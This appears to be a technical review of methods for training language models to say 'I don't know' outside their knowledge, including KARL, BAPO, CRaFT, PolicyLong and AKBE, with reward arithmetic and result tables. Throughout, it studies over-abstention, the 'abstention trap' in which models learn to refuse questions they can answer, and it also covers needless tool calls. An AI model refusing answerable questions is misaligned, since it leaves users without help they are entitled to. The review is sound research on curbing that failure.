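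To observe the change in knowledge directly, Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on questions it already answered correctly with near certainty, so the training data contained almost nothing new to it. They call this rehearsal training. They then retested the model on the full question set. On the multiple-choice set MMLU, before rehearsal, the model gave the correct option a probability below 0.5 on 5,175 questions. After rehearsal on 1,000 questions, that probability rose for 69 per cent of the 5,175. On TriviaQA, 42,457 questions started below 0.5, and only 12 to 23 per cent of those improved, depending on the amount of rehearsal.

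These percentages count any improvement, even a rise from 0.20 to 0.21 on MMLU, which wouldn't change the label. TriviaQA scores were the share of correct answers in ten samples, so they could not show such small changes. The MMLU result could also mean that the model simply became less confident overall, which would raise low probabilities and lower high ones. Low probabilities did mostly rise, and only 13 per cent of the 8,867 questions that started at 0.5 or above improved. The experiment shows that fine-tuning changes the measurements that labels depend on, but not how many labels became wrong.

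Their remedy, CRaFT, excludes questions from the refusal data if they start below the threshold but improve during rehearsal, on the assumption that the model will soon learn to answer them. A second filter selects questions by how consistent the model's answers are, to reduce static conflict. Zhu and colleagues also tested the first filter without the second, which is the closest they come to measuring the harm from outdated labels.

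| Share of questions (%) | Correct, no filter | Correct, filtered | Wrong, no filter | Wrong, filtered | Abstained, no filter | Abstained, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, MMLU | 44.5 | 38.4 | 39.6 | 32.1 | 15.9 | 29.5 |
| Llama-2-7B, TriviaQA | 41.3 | 38.5 | 18.3 | 15.7 | 40.4 | 45.8 |
| Llama-3-8B, MMLU | 63.9 | 62.1 | 21.6 | 18.4 | 14.5 | 19.5 |
| Llama-3-8B, TriviaQA | 45.4 | 43.0 | 13.2 | 11.2 | 41.4 | 45.8 |

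Removing outdated labels produced fewer correct answers and more abstentions in all four rows, and in the four other combinations of model and test set that Zhu and colleagues tried. If outdated labels were the main cause of over-abstention, removing them should have had the opposite effect. Zhu and colleagues' own score still improved in six of the eight combinations, because it subtracts a penalty for wrong answers from the share of correct ones. For Llama-3-8B on MMLU, each wrong answer cancels about two correct ones.

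One reason may be that every version of the training data contained four "I don't know" examples for each ordinary answer. The filter changed which questions had refusal labels but not the share of those labels, so training still pushed the model strongly towards abstaining. Llama-3-8B trained with the complete CRaFT method abstained even more often, on 37.1 per cent of MMLU questions. Dynamic conflict is a plausible cause of over-abstention, but these results give little evidence that it is a major one.

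### Hard examples that become easy

A fixed reference can also fail even when all its labels are correct. Trainers often choose questions that a model finds difficult but can sometimes answer, because GRPO gets no training signal from a group of answers that are all correct or all wrong. If the model's probability of answering correctly, p, is 0.25, about 10 per cent of groups of eight give no signal. If training raises p to 0.95, about 66 per cent give none, although the answer key is still right and the question is still answerable.

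In *PolicyLong*, Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured a similar effect outside reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen2.5-3B by ordinary next-token prediction to handle inputs of 128,000 tokens instead of 32,000. They started from EntropyLong, an earlier method that builds its training data in a single pass with the base model. EntropyLong finds positions in a document where the model's next-token entropy is high, meaning the model spreads probability over many possible next tokens. It then searches for passages that greatly reduce the entropy at those positions when placed before the document. Training on the combined text should teach the model to use information from far back in its input.

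PolicyLong divides training into four stages of a billion tokens each and repeats the search at every stage with the current model and new documents. It raises the entropy threshold from stage to stage. It also adds "hard negatives", passages that resemble the useful ones but were not chosen for helping with the prediction, so the model has to pick out the relevant text.

To see how quickly the base model's choices became outdated, Jia and colleagues took the positions where the base model's entropy was highest and measured them again with the later models. The median entropy fell from 6.63 to 5.34. If those values use natural logarithms, the uncertainty at a typical position fell from that of choosing among about 760 equally likely tokens to that of choosing among about 210. Jia and colleagues don't report how entropy changed at other positions, so some of the drop may not be specific to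 the ones they chose. Positions picked for being extreme under one model will also tend to be less extreme under another.

The second measurement was target-word loss, the negative logarithm of the probability a model gives to the correct word. The helpful passage came before the document, with 0 to 64,000 tokens of filler in between. The loss on the base model's data fell from stage to stage at all six distances, most steeply at the shorter ones. Lower loss means a weaker training signal, because in next-token training the gradient on the correct token's score is proportional to one minus its probability. A token with a probability of 0.9 gets a ninth of the gradient it would get at 0.1.

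Jia and colleagues also compared the difficulty of data made at later stages, defined as the base model's loss minus the loss of the model trained so far. The difference was 0.293 for PolicyLong and 0.185 for EntropyLong at the second stage, and 0.541 and 0.322 at the third. They conclude that re-screening finds harder examples that the model can still learn. But each method's score uses its own trained model, so a larger difference could mean that the data was harder for the base model, that the trained model was better at it, or both.

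### Stored solutions and current successes

Some training methods store worked solutions as well as labels, and the solutions can become outdated even while the question remains answerable. Li, Hong and Lan (2026) express this mathematically in *Localizing Credit at the Divergence*. GRPO gives every token in a failed solution the same advantage, so it can't locate the mistake. To address this, their method shows a correct rollout from the same group to a second copy of the current model. It then trains the model, which doesn't see the correct rollout, to match the second copy's next-token probabilities. The training signal is strongest where the failed solution departs from the successful one.

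Let π(o) be the probability that the current policy produces rollout o, and let R(o) be 1 if o is correct and 0 if not. The policy's distribution over its own successes is

π⁺(o) = π(o) R(o) / p

where p is the success probability. This keeps only the correct rollouts and rescales their probabilities to sum to one. Any correct rollout in the current group is therefore an exact sample from π⁺. A fixed collection of solutions follows some other distribution, s, which doesn't change during training. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures the difference between the two:

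KL(π⁺ ‖ s) = Σ π⁺(o) log(π⁺(o) / s(o))

Suppose a model can reach "Gulistan" either by recalling the treaty's name directly or by recalling that Turkmenchay ended the later war and ruling it out. At the start, half of its successes use each route, and the trainer stores solutions in the same proportions, so the divergence is zero. After training, 90 per cent of the successes use direct recall, and the divergence is 0.9 log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 in natural logarithms. If the success probability rose from 0.3 to 0.8 over the same period, an "answerable" label would have become more accurate while the stored solutions became less typical of the model.

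Li and colleagues conclude that any fixed collection becomes progressively less aligned with the policy, but the formula doesn't imply that the divergence keeps growing. It implies that the divergence will generally be above zero once the policy has changed, because it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. If the stored solutions come from an expert, training on them could bring the policy's successes closer to them. Li and colleagues don't track the divergence during training.

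They also argue that a solution from the current group can't push the model towards a token with zero probability under π⁺, whereas a stored one might. But their proof assumes that the policy gives every token some probability, however small, and under that assumption a stored solution that passes the same correctness check has a positive probability too. In practice, the two differ in degree, since an old solution or one from another source may contain steps that the current policy would almost never take.

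The experiment compares the method with SDFT, which uses a fixed set of solutions. On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, Qwen3-8B scored 28.1 per cent with solutions from its current group and 23.5 per cent with fixed ones. For Qwen3-32B, the scores were 41.7 and 35.8 per cent. The failed attempts shared a median of 58 opening tokens with a correct attempt from the same group, but in 87 per cent of cases they shared none with the fixed solution.

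However, the fixed solutions were the data sets' reference solutions, not successes saved from an earlier version of the policy. They would have differed from the model's own writing from the start of training, so the gap can't be attributed to age. A direct test would save the starting model's correct rollouts and use them throughout training. Li and colleagues mention storing past successes to help with hard problems, but say they haven't investigated the effect of using outdated ones.

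### Frozen against refreshed data

The *PolicyLong* experiments come closer to a fair comparison because they switch re-screening on and off while leaving other components in place. The scores below are averages for inputs of 64,000 and 128,000 tokens on RULER, a set of synthetic tests of retrieval and tracking in long texts.

| Other components in use | Screened once | Re-screened at each stage | Difference |
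|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.66 | 67.14 | +0.48 |
| Rising threshold | 66.88 | 67.12 | +0.24 |
| Hard negatives | 67.46 | 67.56 | +0.10 |
| Both | 67.91 | 68.53 | +0.62 |

Re-screening helped slightly every time. The complete method beat EntropyLong by 1.87 points, and re-screening accounts for at most a third of that. Two other runs took hard negatives from a keyword search and differed only in whether those negatives were refreshed. Refreshing them raised the average over all input lengths from 74.01 to 74.46.

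These small differences could come partly from chance. Jia and colleagues repeated training with three random seeds only for EntropyLong and the complete method, and found a standard deviation of up to 0.16 in the average over all lengths. A gain of 0.10 is therefore weak evidence by itself, but the agreement among all five comparisons is more persuasive.

More frequent refreshing eventually stopped helping. With total training held constant, the average over all lengths was 76.11 with two stages, 76.67 with four and 76.45 with five. It was 74.93 with one stage, but that run was plain EntropyLong, which also lacks hard negatives, so the jump from one stage to two overstates the benefit of refreshing.

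Jia and colleagues say the extra work adds almost no time, since the search for the next stage's data can run while the current stage is still training. But that search must use a model from before the current stage ends, so even refreshed data would be slightly out of date.

These gains concern the choice of text for next-token prediction, and may not carry over to "I don't know" labels. Refreshing might matter more for refusal labels, because an outdated one discourages a correct answer, while an outdated hard example mostly wastes computation. A trainer could test this with two runs that share a starting model, questions, reward and number of samples per label. One run would keep its original labels, and the other would recompute them from the current policy at regular intervals. If the second run gave more correct answers without more false ones, the fresher labels would be the likely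 reason.

Neither Zhu and colleagues nor Xu and colleagues ran this comparison. CRaFT predicts the change in advance and never relabels during training, and RLKF keeps the same reward model throughout. Chen, Zong and colleagues include an offline control in their work on search agents, but their label marks whether a tool is needed. R-Tuning and the online method of Gao and colleagues differ in both the training algorithm and the age of the labels, so comparing them can't separate the two effects.

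## How can training samples be used to track the boundary?

GRPO already samples several answers to every training question, so a trainer can use those answers to label the question, apply the label for one update and then discard it. When the question comes up again, the current policy produces new answers and a new label. KARL, which Gao and colleagues introduced in April 2026, uses this approach. Its labels don't go out of date as the policy changes, as labels from a fixed reference do, but the model can learn to abstain so often that its samples no longer show what it knows.

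### From eight answers to a reward

KARL draws eight rollouts for each question. A program first searches each response for phrases such as "I don't know" and counts any match as an abstention. A larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, then compares the remaining responses with the answer key. Gao and colleagues separated these steps because a judge that did all the sorting encouraged the policy to write ambiguous responses. Such a response could pass as correct if it contained the answer and as uncertain if it didn't.

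If at least one of the eight responses is correct, KARL treats the question as solvable. A correct answer then earns +1, while a wrong answer or an abstention earns −1. If no response is correct, an abstention earns +1 and a wrong answer earns −1.

Suppose the treaty question produces two correct replies of "Gulistan", four wrong treaties and two abstentions. The rewards are two +1s and six −1s, with a mean of −0.5. Their squared distances from the mean add up to 6, so the standard deviation is √(6/8) = 0.866. Each correct answer has an advantage of 1.5 / 0.866 = +1.73, and each of the other six has −0.5 / 0.866 = −0.58. If a later group contains six wrong treaties, two abstentions and no correct answer, the arithmetic is the same, but the abstentions now get +1.73 and the wrong answers −0.58.

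The table compares these advantages with those from two other rewards. One is given only for correct answers. The other, from an earlier method called TruthRL, is fixed at 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer.

| Reward | Correct (2 of 8) | Wrong (4 of 8) | Abstained (2 of 8) | Wrong (6 of 8, none correct) | Abstained (2 of 8, none correct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
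| Correct answers only | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed three-way | +1.51 | −0.90 | +0.30 | −0.58 | +1.73 |
| KARL | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 | +1.73 |

The matching entries follow from GRPO's advantage formula, which cancels any shift or rescaling of the rewards, so the size of the gap makes no difference when a group contains only two reward values. KARL therefore acts exactly like the correctness-only reward in groups with a correct answer, and exactly like the three-way reward in groups without one. KARL and the three-way reward differ only in groups that contain all three kinds of response. In those groups, the three-way reward favours abstention whenever wrong answers outnumber correct ones, while KARL discourages it.

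With a fixed reference, an outdated "I don't know" label can also give a correct answer a negative advantage. This can't happen under KARL, because it takes the label from the same group as the answer, and any correct answer in the group marks the question as solvable.

### The abstention trap

Gao and colleagues saw a failure under the three-way reward that they call the "abstention trap". In a group with only wrong answers and abstentions, the abstentions always have the higher reward, so the update makes abstaining more likely. *EchoSpec* (2026), a paper on search agents, proves that the size of this push doesn't depend on the penalty for a wrong answer. With k abstentions in a group of G, each abstention gets an advantage of √((G−k)/k). One abstention among seven wrong answers therefore gets +2.65 whether the penalty is 0.1 or 10. In the paper's experiments, normalised GRPO with a penalty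 of only 0.1 raised abstention on answerable questions to 61–79 per cent within 50 steps.

Groups containing only wrong answers and abstentions are common early in training. Gao and colleagues sampled eight responses per question from the Llama and Qwen models before training, using Natural Questions and TriviaQA. They excluded groups that provide no training signal about abstention, which are those with only one kind of response or with only correct and wrong answers. Most of the remaining groups contained only wrong answers and abstentions.

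Abstaining then makes further abstention more likely. Suppose a model attempts the treaty question 90 per cent of the time and is right in 30 per cent of those attempts. A group of eight responses will contain a correct answer about 92 per cent of the time. If training on other questions cuts its attempts to 10 per cent, only 22 per cent of groups will contain one, even though the model is still right in 30 per cent of its attempts. In the other 78 per cent, any difference in reward between responses favours abstention. Once all eight responses are abstentions, every advantage is zero, so the reward can't push the model to attempt the question again.

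Gao and colleagues trained with batches of 64, 128 and 256 questions. Accuracy under the three-way reward fell early in all three runs, and the model trained with batches of 64 soon abstained on every question.

GRPO's penalty for moving away from the reference model is too weak to stop the model from learning to abstain on every question. If the reference model abstains on a question once in 10,000 tries, always abstaining has a divergence of log(10,000), or 9.2. Gao and colleagues multiply the divergence by 0.001, so the penalty is about 0.009. Before training, Llama's answers to Natural Questions would have received an average of 0.387 − 0.553 = −0.166 under the three-way reward, while abstaining on everything would have received 0. The comparison is rough because GRPO rescales its rewards, but the gain from abstaining is many times larger than the penalty.

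*Abstention as an Action* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives a further reason. It writes the probability of attempting an answer as σ(v), where v is a number the model learns and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The reward's effect on v and the penalty's pull back towards the reference model are both proportional to σ(v)(1 − σ(v)). This factor is 0.25 when the model attempts half of the questions and about 0.01 when it attempts 1 per cent, so the updates that should restore answering shrink as the model stops answering.

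In their analysis, a model with a separate v for every question would learn to abstain on the right ones. The collapse occurs because questions share parameters, so learning to abstain on hard questions also makes the model abstain on easy ones. It also requires that answering everything loses reward on average, which under the three-way reward means that fewer than half of the answers are correct, as with Llama on Natural Questions.

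The proof covers simplified policies, not the ordinary transformers behind these language models. But Che and colleagues also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model, and within ten updates it stopped answering questions it could still solve. In a single run, a 7-billion-parameter model also stopped answering but later started again. This collapse is easy to miss in a training log because the average reward rises from a negative value towards zero, which looks like progress.

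### Exploring before abstaining

In groups without a correct answer, KARL's reward has the same effect as the three-way reward, so it doesn't remove the trap by itself. Gao and colleagues therefore divide training into two stages of equal length. The first stage applies the correctness-only reward to half of the training data and KARL's reward to the other half. The second stage applies KARL's reward to all of the data.

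The two rewards are the same whenever a group contains a correct answer, so mixing them affects only the groups without one. In the first stage, about half of those groups keep KARL's reward and push the model towards abstention, while the rest have no effect. The weaker pressure gives the model more time to make rare correct answers frequent before the full pressure to abstain begins, and it still preserves some abstentions for the second stage to reinforce.

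The next table shows how Llama's results on Natural Questions changed with the length of the first stage and the share of its data that used the correctness-only reward. The fourth row shows the standard method.

| First stage, share of training (%) | Correctness-only share of first stage (%) | Correct (%) | Abstained (%) | Wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 36.0 | 50.0 | 14.0 |
| 25 | 50 | 40.6 | 40.9 | 18.5 |
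| 50 | 25 | 42.4 | 35.5 | 22.1 |
| 50 | 50 | 42.7 | 40.6 | 16.7 |
| 50 | 75 | 39.3 | 47.0 | 13.7 |
| 50 | 100 | 55.5 | 0.0 | 44.5 |
| 75 | 50 | 43.9 | 32.1 | 24.0 |
| 100 | 50 | 50.6 | 18.0 | 31.4 |

A longer first stage consistently produced more correct answers and, beyond a quarter of training, fewer abstentions. In the extreme case, shown in the sixth row, the first stage rewarded only correctness. After that stage, the model did not abstain in any rollout, so the second stage had no abstentions to reinforce and the abstention rate stayed at zero.

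The effect of the mixture is less regular. Raising the correctness-only share from 50 to 75 per cent should have led to more attempts, but the final model abstained more and gave fewer correct answers. Gao and colleagues report one result per setting, so chance may explain this. They chose the standard schedule because it had the highest combined reliability score, but several other schedules scored within two points of it.

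### Results against the alternatives

Gao and colleagues compared KARL with the other rewards and with R-Tuning, the supervised method that labels questions before training. The figures below are for Natural Questions.

| Share of questions (%) | Llama correct | Llama abstained | Llama wrong | Qwen correct | Qwen abstained | Qwen wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting, no training | 38.7 | 6.0 | 55.3 | 23.0 | 32.5 | 44.5 |
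| R-Tuning | 24.8 | 56.8 | 18.4 | 9.3 | 87.4 | 3.3 |
| GRPO, correct answers only | 56.3 | 0.0 | 43.7 | 37.0 | 0.0 | 63.0 |
| GRPO, fixed three-way | 34.9 | 53.6 | 11.5 | 11.9 | 83.0 | 5.1 |
| KARL | 42.7 | 40.6 | 16.7 | 26.3 | 49.5 | 24.2 |

KARL increased correct answers over the untrained model, by 4.0 points for Llama and 3.3 for Qwen, while greatly reducing false ones. R-Tuning and the three-way reward reduced false answers too, but also reduced correct ones. For Llama, KARL produced 17.9 points more correct answers than R-Tuning and 1.7 points fewer false ones.

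Whether KARL is better than the three-way reward depends on how much a wrong answer matters. With Llama, KARL attempted 13.0 percentage points more of the questions than the three-way reward did, which added 7.8 points of correct answers and 5.2 of wrong ones. With Qwen, it attempted 33.5 points more, which added 14.4 points of correct answers and 19.1 of wrong ones. Someone who considers a wrong answer as bad as a correct answer is good would prefer KARL for Llama and the three-way reward for Qwen. KARL's abstentions also reduced its correct answers, which were 13.6 points lower than correctness-only GRPO's for Llama and 10.7 lower for Qwen.

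KARL's advantage over the three-way reward was clearer on questions from other sources. Relative to prompting, the three-way reward lowered the share of correct answers on the biomedical set BioASQ by 16.8 points for Llama and 18.0 for Qwen. KARL raised it by 1.9 points for Llama and lowered it by 0.2 for Qwen. On BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, the three-way reward lowered Llama's share from 64.3 to 53.4 per cent, while KARL lowered it only to 62.5.

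RLKF, whose reward model stays fixed, did better on Natural Questions than the other older methods. Qwen trained with RLKF answered 24.9 per cent of questions correctly, close to KARL's 26.3 per cent, but answered 31.9 per cent incorrectly. Its abstention transferred poorly to TriviaQA, where it abstained on only 1.7 per cent of questions and answered 56.6 per cent incorrectly. Qwen trained with KARL abstained on 30.9 per cent and answered 17.4 per cent incorrectly.

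KARL's results also depend on how difficult its training questions are. Gao and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question from the untrained Llama to build a hard set, with about 10 per cent of answers correct, and an easy set, with about 90 per cent correct. After training on the hard set, the model answered 43.0 per cent of the test questions correctly, abstained on 38.6 per cent and answered 18.4 per cent incorrectly, nearly the same result as with the standard data. After training on the easy set, it abstained on only 0.5 per cent and answered 51.0 per cent incorrectly.

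The at-least-one rule explains the difference. If a model answers a question correctly 90 per cent of the time, all eight rollouts will be wrong in about one in 100 million groups, so KARL almost never rewards an abstention. If the model is correct 10 per cent of the time, all eight will be wrong in 43 per cent of groups. Filtering out questions that the model usually fails would therefore remove the data that teaches abstention. This data could also disappear gradually if the model learned most of its training set.

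### Does tracking explain the gain?

None of these results shows how much KARL gains from keeping its labels current. R-Tuning and RLKF rely on the starting model's labels, but their training algorithms also differ from KARL's. The three-way reward has no boundary labels at all, so it can't show the effect of outdated labels. Gao and colleagues report no run that keeps KARL's reward, schedule and algorithm but takes the solvable labels from the starting model.

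KARL's ablations suggest that the schedule contributes more than the labels. With the three-way reward, Llama gave 34.9 per cent correct answers, 53.6 per cent abstentions and 11.5 per cent wrong answers. With KARL's reward throughout and no first stage, the figures were 36.0, 50.0 and 14.0. Replacing the three-way reward with labels from each group therefore added 1.1 percentage points of correct answers, and including the first stage added another 6.7. The small gain from the labels makes sense, since the two rewards differ only in groups with all three kinds of response.

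The labels may still be useful, because the schedule may work only with them. If a run used the first stage and then switched to the three-way reward, the second stage might push the model back towards abstaining on questions it had just learned to answer. Gao and colleagues don't report that run either. With results from both missing runs, a trainer could separate the benefit of having labels from the benefit of updating them.

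### Delaying the reward in search agents

*BAPO* uses a similar approach for models that answer complex questions by searching Wikipedia. Its reward for a correct answer depends on how closely the answer matches the answer key, and an abstention earns 0.5 if no rollout in the group is correct. Apart from partial matches and penalties for bad formatting, this gives the same advantages as KARL, because the size of the gap between two rewards doesn't affect them.

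In a pilot with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, this reward alone caused the same problem. The model began answering "I don't know" instead of working on difficult questions, and its accuracy rose less than under the ordinary correctness reward. The full method adds three controls.

The first is a delay in applying the abstention reward. At the start of training, the reward is off unless fewer than 5 per cent of responses are abstentions. It applies fully once validation accuracy has not improved for five consecutive steps. BAPO therefore changes stages when the model seems to have stopped learning, rather than at a fixed point as KARL does. With a 14-billion-parameter model, the abstention rate fell from 20 to 5 per cent in the first 60 steps, then rose above 25 per cent.

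After the switch, BAPO also resamples groups without a correct answer, up to twice, until a correct answer or an abstention appears. This gives the model up to 24 attempts at a question before the trainer treats it as too hard. On questions the model can't answer, resampling also raises the chance of getting an abstention to reinforce.

The third control turns off the abstention reward if at least half of a group's answers differ from one another, because BAPO treats varied answers as a sign that the model is still exploring. An abstention on the treaty question would earn the reward if the model had answered Turkmenchay seven times, but not if it had named seven different wrong treaties. KbPO, described in the first section, does nearly the reverse and selects questions with scattered answers as its clearest examples of missing knowledge. Scattered answers could indicate either exploration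 or missing knowledge, and neither method tests which applies to a given question.

Ablations on the 3-billion-parameter model show the effect of each part. The figures are averages over four test sets, and the share of wrong answers is calculated from the other two figures.

| Reward for abstaining | Correct (%) | Abstained (%) | Wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (correctness only) | 45.1 | 0.0 | 54.9 |
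| 0.5 for every abstention | 30.6 | 53.1 | 16.3 |
| 0.5 if no rollout is correct | 37.8 | 35.2 | 27.0 |
| Same, with delay and resampling | 43.3 | 20.4 | 36.3 |
| Complete method | 44.8 | 16.8 | 38.4 |

Making the reward depend on the group recovered 7.2 points of correct answers, and the delay and resampling recovered another 5.5. Resampling probably accounts for a small part of those 5.5 points, because the method still reached 43.4 per cent when only resampling was removed. As with KARL, the timing of the abstention reward matters about as much as the label. The ablations also lack a run with labels fixed in advance.

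The complete method reduced wrong answers by 16.5 points and correct answers by only 0.3 points, a much better tradeoff than KARL's, although the tasks are too different for a direct comparison. With a 7-billion-parameter model, BAPO gave 1.1 points fewer correct answers on average than correctness-only GRPO, but the share of its attempts that were correct rose by 6.1 points. The four test sets contain only 725 questions in total.

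One of BAPO's results suggests that small differences may be unreliable. When the 5 per cent threshold was set to zero, the model stopped abstaining before the second stage and never resumed, as happened with KARL after a correctness-only first stage. That run should have behaved much like ordinary GRPO, but it scored 40.7 per cent correct, compared with 45.1 for GRPO.

To check whether the abstentions were sensible, the BAPO researchers gave the same questions to models trained only for correctness. Those models failed on 75 to 77 per cent of the questions that BAPO's models declined, compared with 43 to 55 per cent of all questions, so BAPO's abstentions were concentrated on harder questions. However, a similar model could still answer about a quarter of the questions BAPO's models declined.

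### Using the success rate instead of a yes-or-no label

KARL and BAPO reduce eight results to one label, solvable or not, so a group with one correct answer gets the same label as a group with seven. Huang and colleagues use the same rule in REIN but discourage abstention more strongly on solvable questions, where an abstention earns −1 and a wrong answer earns 0.

*TIAR* keeps more of the information. It starts from the three-way reward and estimates p̂, the share of attempts, excluding abstentions, that are correct. It then adds 1 − 2p̂ to the advantage of each abstention. This adjustment is +1 when every attempt fails, 0 when half succeed and −1 when all succeed.

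For the group with two correct answers, four wrong ones and two abstentions, p̂ is one third and the adjustment is +0.33. This raises an abstention's advantage from +0.30 to +0.63, whereas KARL gives the same abstention an advantage of −0.58. TIAR encourages abstention when an attempt is more likely to be wrong than right, while KARL encourages the model to keep trying as long as there is a correct answer to reinforce.

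TIAR changes the advantage rather than the reward because GRPO compares every response with the same group average. Raising the abstention reward to 0.33 in this group would lower the advantage of a correct answer from +1.51 to +1.35. In a test of the simpler version, which changes the reward, average accuracy fell from 67.1 to 66.3 per cent.

The experiment tests fairly cleanly whether using the group's success rate helps, because removing the adjustment leaves the three-way reward and changes nothing else. The benefit was small. With the adjustment, the measure of abstention quality improved on 17 of 31 test sets and accuracy improved on 11 of 24, about what chance would give. The researchers trained each version once, on 656 questions. Many of the test questions have false premises or missing details, so the tests may not detect an improvement in the model's sense of which facts it knows.

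### Feedback on single statements

All these methods assume that a response is correct, wrong or an abstention. But a biography or a long explanation can contain ten true statements and five false ones, and a single label would reward or punish them all together. *On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with RLFH.

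The current policy writes a response, divides it into sentences, and extracts the separate factual statements from each. For every statement, the system retrieves passages from a reference collection, and the same policy judges whether they support it. The five possible verdicts are correct, correct but hedged, vague, wrong but hedged, and wrong. The policy also rates how informative the statement is, from 1 to 5.

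The trainer converts the verdict into a reward, giving more weight to important statements, and assigns it to the statement's last token. If a response names Gulistan correctly but gives the wrong year, the name can receive a positive reward and the year a negative one. A separate reward for informative sentences discourages the model from refusing or writing very little. PPO then updates the policy with these token-level rewards.

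RLFH scores what the current policy has just generated, so the feedback follows the policy as it changes, but it never decides whether a question is within the boundary. The feedback covers only facts the model states, and RLFH has no group of answers from which to estimate how often the model would get a fact right.

Wen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on 10,000 questions from HotpotQA, each of which requires several facts to answer, and measured the share of the models' statements that were correct. The average over three test sets rose from 63.9 to 68.6 per cent for Llama and from 63.8 to 66.8 per cent for Qwen. On HotpotQA, Llama's correct statements per response rose from 4.57 to 6.23, and its incorrect ones fell from 2.44 to 2.10. Qwen gave fewer of both, and the share of biography requests it answered fell from 73 to 59 per cent, so much of Qwen's improvement may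 reflect caution.

Both models did better with finer-grained rewards. Llama averaged 64.7 per cent with one combined reward per response, 66.9 with a reward for each sentence and 68.6 with a reward for each statement. Qwen averaged 65.1, 65.5 and 66.8, in the same order.

Wen and colleagues also compared a judge that changed with the policy with a judge that stayed fixed. Qwen scored 66.8 per cent both with the changing judge and with the original Qwen as the fixed judge. Llama scored 68.6 per cent with the changing judge and 67.5 per cent with the original Llama as the fixed judge. On HotpotQA, the changing judge led to 6.23 correct statements per response, compared with 3.35 for the fixed judge, and about the same number of incorrect ones.

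This comparison resembles the one missing from KARL, but it freezes a different part of the method. The judge checks statements against documents, which requires reading comprehension but no information about which facts the policy can recall. Even the fixed judge scored new responses from the current policy. The result for Llama favours updating the judge, but it doesn't show how much outdated "I don't know" labels harm a model.

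## How can an agent track when it needs a tool?

A language model with a search engine can look up a fact it lacks instead of abstaining. Its training then has to separate questions that need a search from those the model can answer from memory. The boundary between the two changes for more reasons than it would without search. *BAPO* points out that what a search agent can answer depends on how it plans and what its searches return, as well as on what its weights store.

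### Why needless searches multiply

A reward based only on correct answers doesn't penalise unnecessary searches. Suppose that in a group of eight rollouts, four search and are all correct, while four answer from memory and three of them are correct. GRPO gives each correct answer an advantage of +0.38 and the wrong one −2.65. The advantages sum to +1.51 for the rollouts that search and −1.51 for the others, so the update favours searching even though the model could usually answer correctly without it. If all eight rollouts are correct, every advantage is zero, so the update doesn't discourage the needless searches. The model uses the same weights for every question, so a habit of searching can spread from questions that need it to questions that don't.

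*SAAS* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that by step 50 of training with a reward for answer quality alone, almost every rollout included a search. The share of searches made after the model had already found enough evidence kept rising, to about half. In testing, three models trained this way searched on every question they could have answered from memory.

Extra searches take time and can replace a right answer with a wrong one. Chen and colleagues, whose test for whether a question needs a tool appears in the first section, tracked questions that Qwen3-4B answered correctly at training step 20. They grouped the questions by whether the model had searched zero, one or two times. By step 240, the model searched more in all three groups, and misleading results had made some of its answers wrong.

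*Acting Less is Reasoning More!* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) calls the habit cognitive offloading and reports more of it in a larger model. After PPO training, a 3-billion-parameter model averaged 1.7 searches per question on Natural Questions and a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 3.3, although the larger model should have needed fewer.

Reinforcement learning isn't the only cause of unnecessary tool calls. *CARE-PO* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2026) used a judge model to examine 221 attempts by two Qwen3.5 models at GAIA, a set of long tasks that require several tools. Before any further training, 83 per cent of the attempts contained a call that the model could have dropped or merged with another. Training can also reduce tool use. In *OpenThinkIMG* (2025), calls to image tools fell during training from about 0.63 per sample to between 0.10 and 0.12. A correctness reward should increase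 calls to a tool that improves answers, even slightly, and reduce calls to one that often misleads the model.

### Sampling with and without the tool

Chen and colleagues' method, AKBE (Agentic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement), re-estimates at every training step which questions need a search. For each question, the current policy produces 16 rollouts with a Wikipedia search engine and eight without. A set succeeds if at least one of its rollouts is correct, so each question falls into one of four categories: solved both ways, only with search, only without search, or neither way.

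| Category | Any correct with search? | Any correct without? | Target rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-dependent | Yes | No | Correct rollout with the fewest searches |
| Efficiency | Yes | Yes | Random correct rollout without search |
| Hallucination | No | Yes | Random correct rollout without search |
| Both-wrong | No | No | None |

The method then trains the model to reproduce the target, alongside the usual GRPO update:

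L = L_GRPO − λ Σ log π(y* | q)

Here y* is the target for question q, π is the current policy, and the sum runs over the questions in the batch that have a target. The second term makes every target more probable. Chen and colleagues set its weight, λ, to 0.05. The GRPO term uses only the 16 rollouts with search.

The paper gives a worked example for three of the categories. In the Efficiency example, the question asks which African hip-hop group made the album *Donker Mag*. When Qwen3-4B could use a search engine, it wrote that the title was unfamiliar, searched once and found Die Antwoord. Without the search engine, it recalled both the group and the album's release date. The answer from memory becomes the target.

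Another question was which investor the Baupost Group had chosen to run its hedge fund. The model went through several names from memory and answered Warren Buffett. A single search found Seth Klarman, so the question is Tool-dependent and the target is the rollout with that search.

In the Hallucination example, the question was who died first, the film director Maurice Pialat or Arline Burks Gant. The model found that Pialat died in 2003, but its search for Gant returned a page about Barbara Stoddard Burks, who died in 1943. It treated the two women as possibly the same person and answered Gant. Without search, it correctly answered Pialat, based on a 2011 death date for Gant. The rollout without search becomes the target, although its answer may be a lucky guess because there were only two options.

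A Both-wrong question might concern a treaty so obscure that the model never names it from memory and no retrieved passage mentions it. AKBE has no target for such questions. Chen and colleagues leave them to the GRPO term, but that term has no effect either, because all 16 rollouts with search earn the same reward of 0 (unless some break the required format, which earns −1). The GRPO term has no effect on Hallucination questions for the same reason, so the AKBE target is the model's only training signal about the right answer.

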